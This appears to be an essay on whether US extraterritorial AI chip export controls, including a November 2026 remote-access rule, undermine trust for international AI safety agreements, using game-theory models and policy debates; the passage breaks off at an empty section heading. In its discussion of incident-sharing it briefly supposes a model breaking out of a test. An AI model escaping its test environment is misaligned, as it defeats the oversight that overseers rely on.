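# Do extraterritorial compute controls erode the trust needed for future AI safety agreements?

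## What the controls are and what a safety agreement would ask

Compute controls are legal limits on the sale, re-export, rental or use of advanced AI chips and the computing power they provide. The United States has the most far-reaching controls, because American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the chips used to train large AI models. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has restricted who may obtain these chips, first in China and then in a growing number of other countries. Many of the restrictions are extraterritorial, meaning they apply American law to people, firms and goods in other countries, including some that are on good terms with the United States.

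Over the same period, researchers have worked out what international agreements on AI safety might look like. States could verify limits on AI development, share reports of dangerous incidents, or test the most capable ("frontier") models to common standards. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue that agreements could slow a race between nations, and note that key figures in both the United States and China have expressed interest in global approaches. An agreement without the United States would leave out much of the world's frontier AI, so other governments would have to decide how much they trust Washington, meaning how likely they think it is to keep its side of a deal. Its conduct over chips is part of their evidence, but whether that conduct makes them less willing to sign is an open question.

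### How US export law applies abroad

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, apply to goods as well as people, so an American server stays subject to them after it leaves the United States. A trader in Dubai who sells the server to a buyer in Kazakhstan is re-exporting it and may need a BIS licence, just as an American exporter would. A change of user or use within one foreign country counts as an in-country transfer, which may also need a licence.

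The regulations also cover many goods made outside the United States. A foreign product falls under them if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, known as the de minimis threshold. The threshold is usually 25 per cent, but it is 10 per cent for shipments to a few embargoed states such as Iran. The foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made item under US export law because its maker used US technology or tools to produce it, even if the item contains no American parts. Nearly all makers of advanced chips use American design software or production equipment, so the rule lets BIS claim authority over nearly every advanced chip in the world, including those that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that applying this rule broadly to other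 countries' chips and equipment would be "diplomatically and strategically risky".

A chip can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. BIS may require one because of the country the chip is going to, what the buyer will do with it, or where the buyer has its headquarters. Under the second kind of rule, called an end-use control, the same chip going to the same country may need a licence for one use but not for another. Under the third, advanced chips sent to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore have for some years needed a licence because the parent company is headquartered in China.

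The controls previously did not cover rented computing. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that nothing crosses a border when a customer uses a distant machine and downloads no controlled software or technology. A Chinese lab that could not buy chips could therefore lawfully rent them in a third country.

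### The controls from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS closed part of that gap only in November 2026, after four years in which it had loosened some controls while tightening others.

- On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own.
- In October 2023 it reinforced those rules and extended chip controls to two groups of countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly, according to the Carnegie Endowment, out of concern about diversion to China.
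- On 2 December 2024 it claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made items and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as the law firm's summary in Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out.
- In January 2025 it published the diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted the world into three tiers for access to AI chips.
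- In the same week, with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it set new checks for the foundries that make chips and the firms that package them.
- In May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
- In December 2025 the Commerce Department decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best, according to a Semafor report cited in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).
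- In January 2026 BIS moved licence applications for chips of that class bound for China and Macau to case-by-case review.
- In June 2026 the US government used the same export law to cut foreigners off from two AI models.
- On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the diffusion rule.
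- Later that month the Commerce Department put the company Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, a register of firms that need a licence to receive US goods, over suspected diversion of chips to China, as Shilov reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026).

A foreign government would notice the reversals in US controls. Washington published a worldwide licensing scheme, disavowed it within four months and took another eighteen months to repeal it. In 2026 it made one class of chip easier for China to buy, then made the same class harder for Malaysia and Singapore to buy. These reversals may affect trust as much as the strictness of the rules does. A government can adapt to a strict rule that stays the same, but if the rule changes every year, it has little basis for judging how far it can rely on an American promise in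 five years.

### A Malaysian data centre under the November 2026 rule

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips and rents all of them to the Singapore office of an AI lab whose parent company is in Beijing. No American takes part in the contract, and no chip leaves Malaysia.

The chips come under US law even though TSMC made them in Taiwan, because they were made with American technology and the foreign direct product rule for AI chips covers every destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept that worldwide scope in November when it deleted most of the diffusion rule. Building US-origin chips into a mostly Malaysian system would not avoid US law either. The new control has no de minimis level, so covered American items in a foreign product still count, however small their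 share.

The rule applies to computing power supplied, directly or indirectly, to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries. The group has more than 20 members, including China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. The lab's Singapore address therefore makes no difference. Data centres must look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership, so the Malaysian company has to ask who owns the lab.

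That leaves the amount. A licence is necessary only above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. The TPP of a chip is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. In SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* the H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so that

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100

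12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

and the 758th chip crosses the line. At eight chips to a server that is 95 servers. The Johor site, with 15,832,000 TPP, is about a third over. With Nvidia's newer B200, at 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP, the operator would cross the line at 334 chips. The abandoned diffusion rule offers a check on the arithmetic: the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gave its yearly licence-free allowance as 26,900,000 TPP per recipient, the Carnegie Endowment put the same allowance at about 1,700 H100s, and dividing one by the other gives roughly 15,800 again.

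The threshold of 758 H100s is well below what a leading lab uses today, but far above the needs of a university department or a small start-up. It is about half of one per cent of the 150,000 H100s that xAI's Colossus, then among the world's largest clusters, held in June 2025 along with newer chips, by IFP's count. Wasil and colleagues put the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need almost 13 months to do that much work. An operator could not get under the threshold by splitting the chips between two buildings, because BIS counts "linked" data centres that share work as one.

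So the Malaysian company, or its supplier, needs a licence. Who applies, and when, depends on the order of events:

- If the chips are still on order and the seller knows about the Chinese tenant, the seller must have a licence before shipping.
- If the chips arrived earlier for some other use and the tenant comes later, the change of use itself needs a licence. The duty falls on the owner or operator, even one that had no part in the original sale.
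- If the tenant was already there before 19 November 2026, the operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, which would not help a lab training a general model.

A separate requirement covers the chips themselves. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement applies whether or not the buyer has Chinese tenants. If the Johor company ordered 500 more H100s to serve Malaysian hospitals, its supplier would still have to apply. An American-owned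 data centre nearby would not face the same requirement, provided that BIS receives monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Two companies under the same Malaysian law therefore have different access to the same product because of who owns them. A partner government, meaning one on good terms with the United States whose firms are subject to the controls, might object to that more than to the restrictions on China.

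Part of the rule is aimed directly at governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the export control system. The way the rule was made will not have reassured anyone who values consultation. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone other than BIS. BIS issued the rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), although the public may comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of deals that predate the rule.

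Something like the Johor example seems to be happening already. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips while banks hold back loans. They add that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. Washington has defensible reasons for the rule, since the same analysts estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. But the exception for data centres in the United States is awkward to explain to the Malaysian government.

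### Three kinds of safety agreement

A safety agreement could be anything from a shared hotline to foreign inspectors in a company's data centers, and what a government would have to hand over depends on the type of agreement.

Verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to detect two violations that states might want to detect, secret data centres and training runs above an agreed size. Five need little or no consent from the suspected state: satellite and infrared imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need physical access. Inspectors would visit data centres to assess their size, chip factories to count production, and AI developers to interview staff and audit training records and possibly code. The other two need devices on the hardware that would report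 where a chip is or whether someone is using it for a forbidden purpose. Wasil and colleagues expect inspections in particular to raise worries about privacy and sovereignty, and say that whether a state accepts them would depend partly on distrust between nations.

Incident-sharing would require a state to tell others when something goes wrong, such as a model breaking out of a test or someone stealing a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained system. Reporting an incident may be embarrassing, but it also carries greater risks. A useful report has to describe the weakness, and a rival can exploit it before it is fixed. The rival can also cite the report later as evidence of carelessness to justify withholding chips or models. Compliance is hard to check, because a state that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may be hiding them.

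Common testing requires giving testers access to a frontier model, ideally before its release and without some of its safeguards. The two sides also have to agree on what to measure and how much effort to put into drawing out dangerous abilities. A government that hosts foreign testers reveals what its companies' best model can do, and the testers reveal which dangers they worry about and the techniques they use to test for them. For hacking or biological weapons, those techniques are sensitive knowledge.

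How much trust does each need? Suppose a government gains *G* from an agreement if the other side keeps its word and loses *L* if it does not, and suppose it puts the chance of good faith at *p*. Joining is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the government needs only better than even odds. If the loss is four times the gain, it has to be more than 80 per cent sure. The ranking therefore depends on how much a state stands to lose by going first and on whether it can stop once it suspects bad faith.

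By that test, verification by inspectors or devices needs the most trust. A state that has shown foreigners the location, size and contents of its data centres cannot take the knowledge back, and it has accepted a limit on its own AI development in the meantime. Common testing comes next, because it exposes one model at a time under conditions that the host can set and withdraw, though a leak of weights or testing methods would be permanent. Incident-sharing needs the least, because the sender chooses what goes into each report and can begin with minor or already repaired faults. I am less sure of the order of the last two, because testing a model that anyone can already use carries almost no risk for a government, while reporting a serious breach to an adversary could do it great harm.

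Verification is also meant to make trust less necessary, which complicates its place at the top. Wasil and colleagues argue that nations are more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify, and early warning of cheating does reduce the loss from it. But inspections cannot guarantee that the inspecting side will behave well. The chip controls matter here because a verification body would want records of who owns each customer and how much computing power it gets, much like those the November rule already requires. A government that has watched Washington use such information to refuse licences could fear that inspection data would be used the same way. Yet checks might also build trust. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks the buyers of American arms before and after shipment, and Wasil and colleagues credit it with building mutual confidence as well as catching violations.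 Routine checks on chips might likewise get governments and companies used to being inspected.

### The question as a testable claim

Simply comparing countries would mislead, because BIS picked its five countries for their risk of diversion. A state with close commercial ties to China might be unenthusiastic about an American-led agreement even without chip restrictions. A fair comparison has to start with how willing each government was before the controls. Signing agreements, admitting inspectors, reporting incidents and opening models to testers would be better measures of later willingness than speeches, because a minister can denounce a rule in public and still cooperate in private.

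Controls could also encourage safety agreements, since a state that wants chips badly enough may join one to get them. The designers of the diffusion rule meant chips to serve as leverage, with larger allowances for governments that signed agreements with Washington. But Carnegie Endowment analysts predicted in May 2025 that close allies, if the United States shut them out, might restrict joint research until they regained access. The November 2026 rule is only weeks old, too recent to test either forecast.

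The claim to test is that a government whose firms US compute controls restrict more heavily will be less willing, some years later, to join a safety agreement with the United States than a similar government whose firms were spared. If the claim is right, the gap should be widest for verification and narrowest for incident-sharing. The claim is wrong if the restricted governments join as readily as the others, on the same terms and without receiving chips in return.

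## Arguments about how coercion affects later agreement

In theory, compute controls could make governments either less or more willing to sign a safety agreement. The arguments for both effects follow from the same simple game. Two states choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and neither knows whether the other is security-seeking or expansionist. A security-seeking state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, while an expansionist state would rather exploit it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used a series of such games to study the Cold War in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He defines trust as the probability that a state assigns to the other being a security-seeker.

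### A trust game with numbers

Suppose a government is deciding whether to join the United States in an agreement that limits AI training and lets inspectors check. The payoffs here are invented:

- If both sides keep the agreement, the government gets 4.
- If it cheats while the United States keeps its word, it gets 3.
- If both hold back, it gets 2.
- If it keeps its word while the United States cheats, it gets 0.

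This government prefers an honest agreement to successful cheating, so only the fear of getting 0 keeps it out. Let *p* be the chance that Washington acts in good faith. Cooperating is then worth 4*p*, and holding back is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The government cooperates when

4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 2/3.

A government that sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States is acting in good faith will stay out of an agreement, even if Washington is sincere and both would gain. This fits the earlier rule that trust must exceed *L* / (*G* + *L*), which is two-thirds in this case. *L* is 2, the amount by which being cheated is worse than mutual refusal, and *G* is 1, the amount by which an honest agreement is better than successful cheating.

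Now suppose compute controls hurt the government as long as there is no agreement, so that mutual refusal is worth 1 instead of 2. The condition becomes 4*p* ≥ 3*p* + (1 − *p*), and the threshold falls to 1/2. The government that puts *p* at 60 per cent now joins, although it trusts Washington no more than before.

But the government may expect the controls to outlast the agreement. If an honest agreement is then worth only 3.2, the condition is 3.2*p* ≥ 3*p* + (1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to about 0.83, so the government needs more trust than it did before there were any controls.

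| Situation | Both cooperate | Government cheats alone | Both refuse | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Controls that end with a deal | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Controls that outlast the deal | 3.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.83 |

The break-even point is 3.5. Pressure makes a deal easier if lasting controls reduce the value of an agreement by less than half a point, and harder if they reduce it by more. If they reduce it by a full point or more, even near-certainty of American good faith is not enough.

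Much of this depends on keeping the payoff for cheating at 3, which assumes that lasting controls hurt an honest member more than a cheat. That is reasonable if the honest member has given up something that would have reduced the harm from the controls, such as its own large training programme, and the cheat has secretly kept it. If the controls hurt both equally, lowering the payoff for cooperation to 3.2 and the payoff for cheating to 2.2, the threshold would return to 1/2.

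### Beliefs, the cost of having no deal, and assurance

Controls can therefore work in three ways. They can change *p*, which represents the government's beliefs. They can make having no deal worse, as when the value of refusing drops from 2 to 1. Their success can also depend on assurance, a coercing state's promise that the pressure will stop, or not grow, if the target complies. Assurance determines whether the government values the agreement at 4 or at 3.2.

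Beliefs change when an action is more likely from one kind of state than from the other. Suppose a partner government starts out 70 per cent sure of American good faith. It thinks that a trustworthy United States would impose controls like these on its firms with a probability of 40 per cent, and an untrustworthy one with a probability of 80 per cent. When the controls arrive, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

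(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.28 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.54.

That is too little trust for the government to sign the agreement without controls, which requires 0.67, but enough for it to sign the agreement with controls that end on signature, which requires 0.50. So the same controls can erode a government's trust and still make it more willing to sign, and its signature would then be poor evidence that its trust had survived. If the government thought both kinds of United States were equally likely to impose the controls, the controls would not change its trust.

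### Why powerful states find it hard to reassure

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat gives its target a choice only if it comes with a promise not to punish compliance. "One more step and I shoot" works on someone who believes that standing still is safe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) develops this point into a theory. A target has to judge whether the coercer will punish refusal and whether it will make further demands after compliance. Power makes a coercer's threats more believable but also makes its promises of restraint less believable, because a state that would probably win the next confrontation has less reason to avoid one. Only a reputation for restraint, earned by leaving compliant targets alone, can offset this loss of credibility.

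In a March 2018 survey experiment, 1,028 Americans read about an imagined crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the islands that Japan calls the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had later pressed for more. On five-point scales, Chinese military superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.4 and lowered belief in its assurance by about 0.2. A record of keeping the Vietnam deal raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34 and made almost no difference to belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

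The experiment also partly supports advocates of pressure. Chinese superiority reduced resistance overall because it made the threat more credible, and this outweighed the damage to the assurance. However, the median respondent had thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a threat is already believable, extra power may add little to it and mainly weaken the assurance. Chip controls look like such a case, since BIS is already enforcing them. The respondents were members of the public imagining a military crisis, so the effects may differ in size among trade officials.

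*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) finds the same difficulty in efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from building nuclear weapons. Strong states get their way only about a third of the time, and Pauly attributes many of the failures to targets expecting punishment even if they comply. According to Cebul and colleagues, Muammar Gadhafi repeatedly sought and received American assurances against regime change before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme, and the United States arguably broke those assurances when it intervened in 2011.

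*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* finds in its model that threats are widely useful, because they strengthen a state's bottom line, while assurances are necessary only where war would result without them. Nobody expects a refusal to share incident reports to cause a war, so by that reasoning an agreement to share them would not need assurances. An agreement with inspectors may need them, because it is closer to disarmament than to bargaining over a price: the target state gives up secrecy that it cannot get back.

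Cebul and colleagues also expect assurances to matter most when a coercer's next demand would resemble the present one, though they did not test this. Chip controls fit this description well, because a Malaysian operator that drops its Chinese tenants this year could face a lower computing threshold next year under the same regulations. Washington could offer some assurance without loosening the controls, for example by promising not to lower the threshold for five years, but its policy reversals since January 2025 would make such a promise harder to believe.

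### Network hubs and the incentive to leave them

American control over chips comes from a network that other countries joined for commercial reasons. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The idea comes from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which argues that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable domestic institutions can gather information from what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). In financial messaging, the United States could do both as long as its allies agreed. On the internet, it could gather information on its own but lacked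 the domestic institutions to shut other countries out.

The November 2026 rule does both, through its ownership checks and its licences. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington act without the allied consent it needed in finance.

A government that sees a hub used for coercion has a reason to find a way round it. Farrell and Newman begin with the sanctions on Iran that the United States reimposed in 2018, many of which hit foreign firms with no American presence. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Farrell and Newman also raise the possibility that Washington will overuse these tools and that targets will respond. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly warns that overusing leverage could erode the foundations of American power, in an article summarised in Small Wars Journal's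 *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026).

States that depend on a foreign-controlled hub cannot always easily leave it. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's bet on electric-vehicle batteries, observes that a chokepoint exists only while a vital flow runs through a single foreign-controlled channel. States that control hubs therefore resist their dependents' attempts to diversify.

In the trust game, every alternative supplier raises the value of refusing. The partner government whose trust fell to 0.54 joins while refusal is worth 1, but once new suppliers raise that value to about 1.17, the trust needed to join exceeds 0.54 and it stays out. By then the controlling country has lost its leverage, and the partner's trust may not have recovered. Cebul and colleagues note that reputations fade as past behaviour becomes less informative, but last if a state repeats the behaviour.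 By their account, a country that issues new chip rules most years would keep its reputation for coercion.

Targets of coercion can also retaliate. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that other powers now have chokepoints of their own, and *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes US Secretary of State Marco Rubio saying that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. When both sides apply pressure, each has more to lose if they don't reach a deal, and each also has to convince the other that it will stop applying pressure.

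### The case for pressure first

McGuire makes the strongest case for pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. McGuire, who led US policy towards China on AI at President Biden's National Security Council, argues that Beijing cares far more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and that it treats safety talks as a way to get technology. China is about eight months behind, and McGuire argues that it will not accept an agreement that holds it back as long as it thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating.

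McGuire proposes tightening the controls until the American lead is 18 or 24 months. According to these figures, Chinese firms are vulnerable because China will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as US firms have. McGuire expects that Beijing, facing a wide and growing gap, would begin to see limits on American AI as worth having, and would comply with an agreement for fear that superior American models would catch it cheating. McGuire rejects both loosening the controls in the hope of good faith and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements within nine months of that crisis, after earlier negotiations had produced nothing.

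Almost all of this works by making the lack of a deal worse. Fear of reprisal also makes cheating less attractive, which can matter even more. If the payoff were 2 instead of 3 for cheating and 1 for refusing, the game's threshold would fall to 1/3. McGuire's claim is coherent on these terms, and the pressure is real because China depends heavily on American computing power.

The plan is weak on assurance. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks, so no concession China made there could bring relief from them. By Schelling's test, the controls would then offer China no choice and would only hold it back while the two sides discussed something else. China would gain a limit on American AI from a deal, but the United States would be far ahead and hard to punish for breaking it. Cebul and colleagues would expect assurances to be least believable in that position. McGuire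 also thinks any agreement with China would be impossible to verify at present, and a larger American lead might help Washington detect violations without helping Beijing do the same.

How much China is asked to give up also matters. A student prize essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), borrows three conditions for economic pressure to work from the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the product more than the seller needs the sale, have no ready substitute, and face a demand small enough to accept. Beijing might be able to accept a ban on AI systems that help design biological weapons. It is much less likely to accept permanent second place, and a campaign to widen the gap as far as possible looks like a demand for that.

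McGuire's argument hardly mentions partner governments, though much of the pressure would fall on them. McGuire wants to close the loopholes that let Chinese firms smuggle chips through other countries or rent them remotely, and Washington can do that only by regulating firms in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. Under Drezner's theory of conflict expectations, friendly governments may concede more readily than adversaries because they expect fewer disputes. But McGuire's plan offers them nothing in return for the burden, and each new rule gives them another reason to revise their beliefs about Washington.

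### The case for keeping safety talks separate

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reply in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that McGuire treats the talks too much like arms control. Writing for the Brookings Institution two months after the summit, they propose regular meetings where government specialists would compare ways of assessing and reducing a few risks. They suggest starting with models that help with cyberattacks, models that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable outputs that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government wanted that policy anyway, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting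 of the announcement.

MacCarthy and Schonander, like McGuire, would leave export controls out of safety talks. McGuire wants to stop Beijing from bargaining over chips. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to stop Washington from using the talks to limit China's models, for instance by pressing Chinese companies to give up open-source releases. They rule out offering China better chips in exchange for such a concession.

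In the trust game, their proposal changes the payoff for being let down. A government that describes its testing methods and hears little back loses little. If that outcome is worth 1.8 instead of 0, and the other payoffs are as they were before any controls, the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/6. Simply making an agreement smaller would not have this effect, because dividing all four payoffs by ten leaves the threshold at 2/3.

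MacCarthy and Schonander hope that such exchanges will restore enough trust for the two governments to discuss red lines later. Kydd used a two-round version of the game, with lower stakes in the first round, to study whether small steps can do this. The first step has to involve a large enough sacrifice to deter a state that intends to cheat, but one small enough for an honest state to risk. Kydd concluded that honest states can always find such a step, however little they trust each other at the start. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst of one another, disagree. If they are right, chip controls can't erode much trust because little exists.

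In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the two-round game for money. Players knew their own incentives, but knew only the odds that their partner would rather cooperate than exploit them. Those odds ranged from one in three to two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes. When the first-round stakes were lowest, fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative first moves came from players who preferred to cooperate. That share rose to nearly 85 per cent at the highest stakes, but players who preferred to cooperate were also less willing to risk doing so in the first round. Pairs in which both players preferred to cooperate were most likely to do so in the second round when the first-round stakes were in between.

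These results count against both policies. An exchange of best practices carries almost no risk, so a government that means to cheat can also take part, and attendance alone is weak evidence of good faith. MacCarthy and Schonander would need to add something riskier fairly soon, such as early warning of a serious incident. McGuire's policy is harder to defend because low initial trust did lasting damage. When the chance of an honest partner was one in three, pairs of honest players failed to cooperate in 60 to 80 per cent of games, even at moderate stakes. If years of maximum pressure lower trust, reassurance may work less well when negotiations begin. The players were students competing for a dollar, so the results may not apply to heads of government, although Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation.

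Some historical evidence supports starting early. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that Washington shared technology for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, and that earlier contact between specialists helped. The lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour it. RAND thinks talks about risk management and incident reporting are safer than technical cooperation, because a test of a model's hacking ability can also help train that ability. The testing protocols on MacCarthy and Schonander's list could carry the same risk.

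Governments still judge Washington by its controls when those controls are left off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves call the June 2026 dispute over foreign access to Anthropic's models a setback to stable AI governance in the United States. According to McGuire, the Chinese side complained about chip controls at the only earlier government talks, in Geneva in 2024. Separate talks can reduce what each side risks in negotiating, but they cannot prevent a new rule from changing what a government believes about Washington, and they include no promise about future rules.

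### Whether chips make a good bargaining chip

McGuire's argument depends on China having no good substitute for American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes this, on the grounds that smugglers get chips through third countries, developers get more out of less computing power, and much of the value of AI comes from using smaller models widely. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. If this is right, China loses less by refusing a deal than McGuire supposes. The evidence does not settle the matter, because Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and a company that does well with few chips might do better with many. One plausible way to reconcile the two views is that China would lose a lot by refusing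 a deal now but less each year, in which case leverage that Washington saves for a future treaty may be gone by the time it is needed.

Chatham House also objects to Washington's reversals. While the Trump administration was relaxing controls on the H200 chip and putting a 25 per cent tariff on it, Congress was trying to tighten controls. Partners cannot plan around such conflicting policies, and Chatham House advises them to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. This argument is as much about whether the United States can give reliable assurances as about what partners believe, because a president who wants to promise stable access cannot bind Congress or a successor.

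Bargaining with export controls is a departure from past practice. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, American export controls historically relied on multilateral coordination, for example through the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, and governments never treated them as bargaining chips. When a control has a stated security purpose, the target knows what would have to change before the control could end. Once Washington is willing to trade the control for something else, the target may get relief sooner, but it may also face a new demand sooner.

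Chatham House wants several layers of controls, including computing thresholds and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, and it wants the United States to build them with its partners. In November, BIS unilaterally adopted a threshold and checks on cloud customers.

### Whether easing the controls would restore trust

Some supporters concede that the controls have done diplomatic harm but argue that this is no reason to lift them. They say that the damage to trust is already done, and that easing the rules would lose the United States its advantage without regaining Beijing's trust. On this view, states disarm as part of a treaty, and a state that gives up its leverage beforehand may get no treaty.

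This argument assumes that further controls no longer change countries' beliefs, only how much they lose without a deal. That is plausible for China, which learns little from a fifth year of controls that it didn't learn from the first four. It is much less plausible for Brazil or Malaysia, which came under the new licence requirement only last month. Each extension of the controls to another country or product does further damage to trust.

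Critics reply that trust is a matter of degree. A government that withdraws a harmful measure may earn less trust than one that never imposed it, but more than one that keeps it in place. They add that Washington already has plenty of leverage over Beijing but too little trust. They compare withdrawing a measure to the partial reversal of President Trump's tariffs, which restored some of the value that assets had lost. The comparison is loose because investors were pricing future trade and did not have to judge whether Washington would keep a treaty.

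*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) offers a better test. It finds that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take more risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Easing a control therefore builds trust only if an untrustworthy United States would have been less likely to do it. Selling H200s under a 25 per cent tariff fails that test, because it raises revenue whatever the seller's intentions. If relations did not improve after such sales, that would be weak evidence about whether a riskier concession would work. Lifting a control without payment, and promising not to reimpose it, would give Beijing stronger evidence of US intentions, but the United States would lose leverage if Beijing did not respond.

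### Where the predictions differ

Some disagreements between these positions should show up in what governments do:

- After controls tighten and the American lead grows, McGuire expects China to accept limits that it had refused before. Chatham House expects more workarounds and more spending on alternatives, with no better offer.
- After Washington eases a control at some cost to itself, those who say the price is already paid expect no change in cooperation. Their critics expect a partial recovery.
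- If safety talks can stay separate, a new chip rule should not affect who attends the next meeting or what they discuss. Cancelled meetings, or delegations that keep returning to chips, would mean that the separation had failed.
- If assurance is what governments lack, a believable promise to freeze the controls should make them more willing to sign even though they receive no more chips.
- If the hub argument is right, pressure should bring its best results early, and restricted governments should become harder to persuade as they find other suppliers.

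Comparing joint and unilateral rules would help show why partner governments object to compute controls. If they accept a restriction that they helped write but resist the same restriction when BIS imposes it alone, they object to how Washington acts, and their resistance probably stems more from their beliefs about Washington than from lost sales.

The terms of an agreement would also be better evidence of trust than the number of signatures. A government that signs mainly to avoid the consequences of refusing would probably agree to share information about incidents but still resist inspectors in its data centres.

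## Statistical studies and survey experiments on sanctions

No study has measured whether chip controls make governments less willing to sign safety agreements. The closest quantitative evidence concerns economic sanctions, which restrict trade or finance to punish a government or make it change its policies. Researchers have looked for a backlash against sanctions in records of past disputes, central banks' accounts and surveys.

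### Why friendly governments concede more

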